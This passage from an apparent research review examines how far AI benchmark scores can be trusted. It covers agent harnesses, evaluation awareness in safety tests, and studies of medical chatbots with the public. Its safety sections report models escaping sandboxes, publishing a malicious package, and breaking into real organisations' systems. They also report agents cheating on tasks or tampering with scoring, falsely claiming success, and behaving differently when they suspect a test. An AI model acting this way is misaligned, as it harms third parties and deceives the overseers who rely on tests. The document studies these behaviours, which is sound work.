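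Time limits can explain part of the difference in scores between harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly slowed the models down, and under the normal limit the benchmark counted slow work as failure. More than half of all failed runs had run out of time.

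Computing resources matter as well. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources, keeping everything else the same. When they strictly enforced the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends for each task, technical errors ended 5.8% of attempts. The share fell to 2.1% with three times as much, and to 0.5% with no limit.

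The score did not change significantly between the recommended amount of resources and three times that amount, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra resources let the agent use methods that would otherwise have been impossible. In one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages. With little memory, the installation fails before they have written any code, while a model that programs the mathematics itself can still succeed.

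Removing the strict limits entirely raised scores by six points. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under three points unless the competing agents ran in matching, documented conditions. Matching conditions should cancel out much of the effect of the limits, though a generous limit may still help some models more than others. Anthropic has tested this effect rigorously only on its own models.

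Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. The long limit removes one source of noise, but the score reflects little about speed, which many users care about. The benchmark's version numbers also indicate how to handle old results. If the first number changes, the agents need to be run again. If the second changes, only their saved work needs regrading, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

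### Whether success required the intended ability

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking a benchmark's whole protocol, meaning everything an agent can see and do as well as how the grader scores it. A score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. An agent can follow the rules and still succeed without it. For example, searching the web is normal behaviour, but if a task is meant to test scientific reasoning, an answer found online is not evidence of reasoning.

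Their audit uses a language model as a judge. It asks whether the protocol put a shortcut within reach, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Where a fair comparison exists, they also calculate

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

The audit covered 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and found problems in 431, or 18%. Of these, 331 came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where the judge flagged 67% of the transcripts. All the Frontier Science transcripts in the audit were passes, so the 67% is a share of successes, not of all attempts. On a smaller benchmark, AutoLab, the judge flagged 24 of 36. The rate was below 22% everywhere else, and in five sets of transcripts the judge flagged none.

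In the five cases with a fair comparison, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues do not treat these cases as typical, and for five of the benchmarks they had selected transcripts that looked suspicious. Four of the five sets without problems came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily check.

The judge makes mistakes too. On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled, it correctly flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 with genuine reasoning. The correction that Aggarwal and Hu used for SWE-bench would raise the 67% to about 84%, but 12 transcripts are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate well. The default judge, GPT-5.5, had also produced 283 of the 494 Frontier Science transcripts.

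### Checking recorded passes again

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, start from passes that a benchmark has already recorded and check four properties of each:

- The benchmark's own grader gives a pass again when it is rerun on the saved work.
- The values in the answer come from work that the transcript shows.
- The agent's final message does not make a seriously false claim of success.
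- The result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

Five models were tested on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and five on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On each benchmark, fewer than half of the passes met all four conditions.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Passes left after regrading and repeated runs | 34 | 90 |
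| Passes left after all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

GPT-5.5 judges the answer values and final messages by a majority of three votes. Sediqin and colleagues point out that most of the rejections do not depend on this judge, since regrading and repetition alone removed 50 of the 84 passes on one benchmark and 90 of the 180 on the other. However, regrading still relies partly on model judgement, because a model first labels how serious each of the grader's requirements is.

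On Agents' Last Exam, people checked all 63 cases in which the judge had flagged an answer from one of two models as unearned, and they agreed with every one. How reliably the judge catches such answers is less certain. When the researchers planted unearned answers in clean transcripts, it caught 36 of 38 planted in one way but only 2 of 45 planted in another. A false claim of success also doesn't show that the agent knew the claim was false.

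Even a deserved pass could be rejected, so the table does not show that most passes were undeserved. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for rejection was that the result changed between runs, which happened for 68 of the 180 passes. An agent that solves a task nine times in ten, and passed it on the recorded run, has a 34% chance of failing at least one of the other four runs. Its pass was genuine, but a single pass is poor evidence that it will succeed every time. On Agents' Last Exam, a pass also fails the first check if the grader can't be rerun on saved work, which was true of 11 of the 108 tasks.

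Two rounds of the stability check gave different results. In one round of five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed band on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another round, with the same settings and 50 of those tasks, it changed band on 46%, or 23 tasks, when the other round's rate would have predicted about 13. Five runs are enough to show that many results change, but too few to measure precisely how many.

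## Safety tests that models may recognise as tests

An agent that solves a hard task in a test has shown that it can solve it, but most safety tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance to do harm. Good behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the model would behave the same way in real use, and a model that detects the test might not. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested.

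### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

People often run three claims together under this term, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell tests from real use | It sorts transcripts of both kinds better than chance, or its internal activity differs between them | Whether it does this unprompted |
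| The model says it may be in a test | Its reasoning or answers mention the possibility | Whether the statement reflects what drives its behaviour, and what silence means |
| The model behaves differently because of it | Its behaviour changes when researchers change only the signs of a test | Whether the effect is as large in other settings |

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that models doing this task could tell tests from users' real conversations better than chance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) objects that this shows only that models can classify transcripts, not that they recognise when they are being tested themselves. An image classifier can similarly tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer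 is indoors.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) partly meets the objection, because each model under study produces its own test transcripts. It has 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The benchmark gives a model each transcript with a question about where it came from, then combines the answers to many such questions into a probability that the transcript is a test. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest are records of agents at work, mostly on code. A model could therefore label 62% of the transcripts correctly from their format alone, by calling every chat a test and every agent session real. *EvalDetectBench* keeps the two formats in separate sets, so researchers can avoid this problem by comparing chats only with chats.

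*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the layer where it worked best. But a probe can pick up differences in topic or style that happen to go with tests, and its success doesn't show that the model uses those differences.

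In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' safety decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. They studied long agent tasks in which a warning, restriction or obstacle calls for such a decision. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested.

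The real decisions may have been easier, but the researchers also ran an experiment that changed only what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models with the largest gaps were also the ones that most often wrote down a wrong purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning to finish the task. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a score too low as well as too high.

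### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain an agent. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

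The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A short calculation shows why this makes the 3.1% harder to interpret. The observed rate of unsafe behaviour is

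observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × u

where s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is the rate of unsafe behaviour in those scenarios, and u is the rate in the others. Suppose that s was 96% in the sandbox tests as well. An observed rate of 3.1% would then fit a u of zero, with a at 3.2%. It would also fit a u of 77.5%, if the model never misbehaved while it suspected a test. The total alone can't narrow that range, and u is the rate that matters most for real use.

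The 3.1% still holds for those scenarios. The 96% comes from a different test, and a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. There is also weak evidence that suspicion isn't what keeps the rate low. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet Opus 5.5 behaved almost equally well in the sandbox. The evidence is weak because the models differ in other ways. A better test would keep each scenario otherwise the same, vary the signs that it is a test, and check whether the rate changed.

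XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed in October over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they recognised the test.

### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models mistook real organisations' systems for simulated ones and broke into them during cybersecurity exercises. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

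Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, largely accepted that the model believed this. By September, the company thought it had been wrong to infer the model's beliefs solely from what it had written.

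Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning at only 1% of its steps.

The researchers also replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, and changed the evidence it saw. When they added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

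Claude Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It engaged the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when a business registration record was added as further evidence that the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Testing only whether the model thought its surroundings were real would have missed the cause.

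AISI had its own incident in July, during an exercise in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes everything as simulated in its reasoning.

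Anthropic is more cautious about its own simulated versions of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of a hacking exercise, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In all of their harmful runs, the newer models had written, correctly, that their environment was fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke misbehaviour.

The advice from Järviniemi and colleagues still seems sound, because Mythos 5 gave the same justification when it was wrong. But the 82% figure poorly predicts how often the model would do harm in real use. Even in AISI's exercise, which had real internet access, the figure was 21%, though it counted a different set of actions.

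### What a cheating rate generalises to

Even a model that never suspects a test may behave differently in situations that the test leaves out. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

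The difference between those two models on these scenarios is far too large to be due to chance, but it is much less certain what the rates imply about other situations. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% could mean that it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of situations in which agents can cheat, that result would be compatible with the model sometimes cheating in anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of such situations.

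Gray Swan wrote the tests, so they aren't a random sample. It keeps them private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from judging what they represent. The category is also broad. In one example Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and never filed a report. Gray Swan also includes tampering with the scoring software in it, which may come from a different tendency.

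The wording of the instructions can change the measured rate of cheating severalfold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and had every transcript audited. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheaters would fail. For four models, though, a prompt meant to prevent cheating increased it. METR (2026), which found a high rate of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, also believes that the prompts in a harness can affect such rates. Measured rates also depend on how well cheating is detected. AISI uses a language model to find cheating in transcripts and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model may miss cases.

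*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a stronger claim in its title and goes on to specify settings where the stakes are higher. An experiment by Anthropic gives the claim some support. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained in environments that rewarded cheating carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. This shows what deliberate training in cheating can lead to, but it doesn't show that a model's rate of cheating on everyday tasks predicts its conduct elsewhere.

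Two of Anthropic's simulated tests suggest caution about such predictions. One is the hacking exercise, and the other gives models coding tasks that they can't complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
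| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, and Anthropic warns against relying on the order. Even so, a buyer who saw only the left-hand column would have thought Mythos 5.1 was one of the riskier models, although it never tried to leave the sandbox. In its text, Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate.

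### The comparison with ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, criticise research on "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Trainers reported striking feats, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

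The paper criticises scheming research for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in terms of beliefs and intentions that the data don't establish. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions and compared it with a model told to answer correctly. The model underperformed when told to, which an obedient model would also do. In another, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. That is good evidence of cheating, but the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which might just be bad moves.

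Summerfield and colleagues answer several objections in advance. One is that a single case is enough to show that a model can scheme, and that the possible consequences justify acting on weak evidence. They accept that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but want to know how often the behaviour recurs, and argue that high stakes should not change how researchers assess the evidence. They also consider a compliant model that can scheme less dangerous than one that tends to scheme, because people can tell the compliant model what to do. Another objection is that models' written reasoning shows them scheming. Summerfield and colleagues call such reasoning suggestive, but doubt that it fully reflects what produces the answer. They concede that AI changes much faster than apes do, so waiting to run every control condition could make a finding useless.

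The 2026 incidents support parts of both positions. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 supports the warning against taking written reasoning literally, and its replays with altered evidence are the kind of controlled comparison the paper recommends. But early reports of harmful behaviour can no longer be dismissed as products of contrived fiction, because real organisations suffered the break-ins. The incidents are still poor evidence of scheming, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

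### Tests built from real records

The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real use, but this is difficult. Anthropic notes that the human messages in its simulations are written by a language model and can read that way. Evaluators can avoid this problem by taking a record of real events, cutting it just before an important decision, and letting a new model continue from there.

Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, and the results depended heavily on the record. At the chosen points, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue the attack in all replays of the Mythos 5 incident, about half of those from the Opus 4.7 incident, and almost none from an incident involving an unreleased research model. Mythos 5.1 varied less, declining in roughly 85%, 82% and 75% of replays respectively. A test built from only one of these records could have suggested that Opus 5 always declines or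 that it almost never does.

Replaying real records has its own problems. The new model inherits another model's earlier actions, which can influence what it does next. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action. The replays also covered only one decision, whereas the original runs lasted for hours. Because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, future models may have trained on it.

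Another limit of ordinary usage data is that serious failures may be rare. Even if a model behaves well in 10,000 independent replays, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 3,300. A failure rate that high could mean many failures a day for a model with millions of users.

Hsu and Arnesen instead use real data as a standard for checking the tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between test results and real data, which can show that a test is misleading even if nobody knows why. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among its methods, along with fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. The obstacle for outsiders is access to the data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one reason why testing only the final version of a model is not enough, and proposes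 giving external evaluators the same access as a company's employees. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it is working to become such an evaluator.

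## Medical questions: exam scores and people seeking advice

Researchers can similarly use hospital records to check medical benchmarks, many of which consist of exam questions. The most widely used, MedQA, is a set of multiple-choice questions from the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each describes a patient and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. The usual pass mark is about 60%, and developers present higher scores as evidence that a model has medical knowledge.

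Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested them on exam-based benchmarks. Examiners refined the medical licensing exam over decades by observing how human candidates performed, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that a pass means the same for a model. They want benchmark makers to state what a score is meant to show, and hospitals to check that claim against their own records, which could stay private if hospitals published only the results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 45% did not address how scores relate to clinical performance.

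### Comparing MedQA with hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tried out such a check on MedQA with records from a large academic hospital. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. They then tested models on the questions and the real cases, and calculated

α = P(correct on a real case | correct on the matching question)

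| Model | MedQA questions | Real cases | Real cases after a correct exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the other three if every question has ten matching cases.

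MedQA scores barely predicted which model would do best on real cases. Alaa and colleagues' figures for seven models give a correlation of −0.06, though they call it modest. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the real notes, the correlation is 0.18. Both numbers are very imprecise because there are so few models.

For individual models, the questions were more informative than the paper suggests. Alaa and colleagues find that α is only slightly higher than overall accuracy on real cases, but overall accuracy includes the cases that count towards α. It is fairer to compare α with accuracy on the cases whose matching question the model got wrong, and for most models that difference is large. MedQA therefore seems to measure some knowledge that models can apply to real notes, even though their accuracy falls when they have no options to choose from.

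Doctors had written those notes, but members of the public who ask a chatbot for advice must themselves decide which symptoms to mention and what to do about the answer.

### A randomised trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Bean also led the 2025 review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They added unnecessary details so participants had to pick out what mattered, and revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

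The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model. One used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses, at most two per person. Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

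| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right care about as often as the control group, but were significantly worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if 34% of people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

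The models outperformed their users by about 60 points on conditions but only about 12 on care. The scoring may explain part of the larger gap. An answer was correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so a model that lists many conditions has more chances than participants, who named 1.33 on average. The choice of care has only one right answer, so it doesn't have this problem, but the models did much worse on it. Llama 3 was right less than half of the time, and its lead over its users was not statistically significant.

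### Where the information was lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% of the time when they had the full scenario, so some of the necessary information had never reached them. Participants then often left out the conditions the models had mentioned, and at most 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant one. On average, success fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

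Participants struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back details to test the model. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In the most extreme case, two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage,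 and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Real users have these habits too, as well as people acting out a scenario. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that users often leave out context and ask leading questions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

To see whether an exam would have predicted the trial's results, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. For each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they compared the model's exam score with the participants' success rates. The exam score was higher than the participants' success at naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their success at choosing care in 26. Exam scores and success rates were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases the model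 scored above 80% while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The small number of questions on some topics may partly explain the missing correlation. Only six questions were about tinnitus, for example, and a model that answers 80% of such questions correctly has a standard error of 16 percentage points on a set of six. Noise like this can hide a moderate correlation, but it can't explain why the exam scores were so much higher almost everywhere.

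The researchers then repeated the trial with simulated patients played by GPT-4o, which was told to act as someone without medical knowledge. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right care or none did.

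A simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line for each model:

success of real people = a + b × success of simulated patients

If b is 1, people also do 10 points better on scenarios where simulated patients do 10 points better. For the choice of care, b was between 0.20 and 0.33. These values may understate how well the simulation predicts people's results, because the simulated patients' all-or-nothing results would lower b even if the same scenarios were hard for both groups. For naming conditions, though, b was between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation gave no useful warning of which scenarios people would find hard.

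More lifelike simulated patients may not solve this problem. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang, 2026) found that people struggled to tell replies from patients played by GPT-4o from those of real patients. Yet GPT-4o, with different instructions, was a poor substitute for the human participants in Bean and colleagues' study. Each reply can sound natural even if the simulated patients as a group mention more symptoms, or follow advice more often, than real people do.

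*VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, which lowered one model's diagnostic accuracy from 84.5% to 69.2%. This change is in the right direction, but *VeriSim* validated its simulation with ratings of quality and realism, which don't show whether real users would get similar results. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that conclusions about an assistant also depend on which conversations researchers used to train the simulated users.

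HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is closer to real use than an exam is. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries and that physicians wrote the grading criteria. But the criteria apply only to the model's reply, not to what the user does next, and there appears to be no published comparison of HealthBench scores with outcomes for users.

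When researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health feature on written cases, a company spokesperson objected that the feature is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and give more context (Advisory Board, 2026). The objection is reasonable, but a conversation won't necessarily improve the result. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models did worse in conversation than with the full written case.

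### Newer models, real symptoms and trained users

The participants in that trial used models from 2024, described fictional illnesses and received £2.25 each. People with real symptoms can feel them and have more at stake, so they may describe them better, but fear may also make them describe their symptoms worse.

Greater medical knowledge alone is unlikely to close the gap in naming conditions, because the older models already succeeded about 95% of the time on their own. They had more room to improve in choosing care, where newer models still make mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems and found that all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than was needed.

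Better questioning might help more. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin only after somebody has put the patient's problem into words, which doctors normally do by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the accepted diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested how follow-up questions affect a chatbot's diagnostic accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions. Those four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. Their lists of up to five possible diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a clinician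 in 72% to 78% of cases.

This suggests that a chatbot can recover some of the missing information by asking for it. But the study scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it or did next, so it doesn't address the larger loss in Bean and colleagues' trial. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and some may have already known it when they described their symptoms. The user-led version also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not especially new.

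Another option is to have a chatbot collect the information and leave the decision to a doctor. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 2,069 patients and relatives at two hospitals in China. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for people who talked to the chatbot before seeing a specialist and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't. The reduction was about the same whether or not staff helped people use the chatbot. Untrained people with real illnesses can therefore give a chatbot information that doctors find useful. The trial did not test whether they could act safely on the chatbot's advice alone.

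Medical training helps people use a model's advice, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but they also gave up their own correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong. A citation that seemed to support the model's answer made them more likely to accept good advice and much more likely to accept bad advice.

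Decisions that reviewers rate more highly may not lead to better health either. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who have three years' training, to work with or without an AI tool. Reviewers were more likely to rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate. But treatment failed for 2.2% of the AI group's patients and 2.0% of the other group's. With adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were too rare for the trial to rule out a modest benefit.

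In Kenya, too, clinical officers often did not fully follow good advice. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%.

None of these trials repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison using the leading models of late 2026, so it is still unknown whether the gap has narrowed for the public. The closest is a trial of 6,360 people in China, described in Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. Participants answered questions about diagnosis and urgency without help, then answered again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models. The trial is complete, but its results do not appear to have been published.

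## What the cases share, where they differ and how far the checks can be trusted

In the eight cases, researchers read documents ranging from benchmark papers to hospital notes and observed AI systems' output, from single answers to conversations with the public. They found errors that raise scores and others that lower them, often in the same benchmark.

| Case | Material analysed | Runs or observations | Main error | Effect on scores | Left open |
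|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 445 published benchmarks | Papers | None | Missing definitions and evidence of validity | Unknown | Whether a badly documented test still measures well |
| MMLU and GSM8K | Answer keys | Models on original, new and altered problems | Wrong keys, memorised problems | Wrong keys lower them, memory raises them | Wrong keys that experts and models both accept |
| 56 benchmarks on 53 models | Makers' descriptions | All models on all benchmarks | Tests with one label rank models differently | A change in meaning more than in level | How much agreement comes from general ability |
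| SWE-bench audits | Issues, tests, original fixes | Agents' attempts, probes of memory | Strict tests, weak tests, leaked fixes | Strict tests lower them, the rest raise them | Many faults in tasks that models passed |
| SWE-bench maintainers | Test results | Maintainers' reviews of patches | Tests ignore code quality | Raised by about 24 points | What agents would do after feedback |
| Agent benchmarks | Tasks and graders | Transcripts, repeated runs | Credit without the work, crashes, time limits | Both directions | Behaviour that nobody searched for |
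| Safety tests | Published results | Transcripts, replays with altered evidence | Models may act differently in a test | Either direction | Unvoiced suspicion, conduct in real use |
| Medical questions | Exam questions | Models on hospital notes, people seeking advice | Exams leave out the user | Raised | Results for people with real symptoms |

Errors that lower scores are usually easier to find than errors that raise them, because developers have good reason to investigate when their model fails but little reason to question a pass. When they investigate failures, they find wrong answer keys and overly strict tests.

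Comparisons with real use also found gaps in both directions. Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests, and members of the public did far worse with a chatbot than the chatbot did alone, so both benchmarks made the models look more useful than they were. OpenAI's models, however, made worse safety decisions in tests than in real use.

### What combining the methods adds

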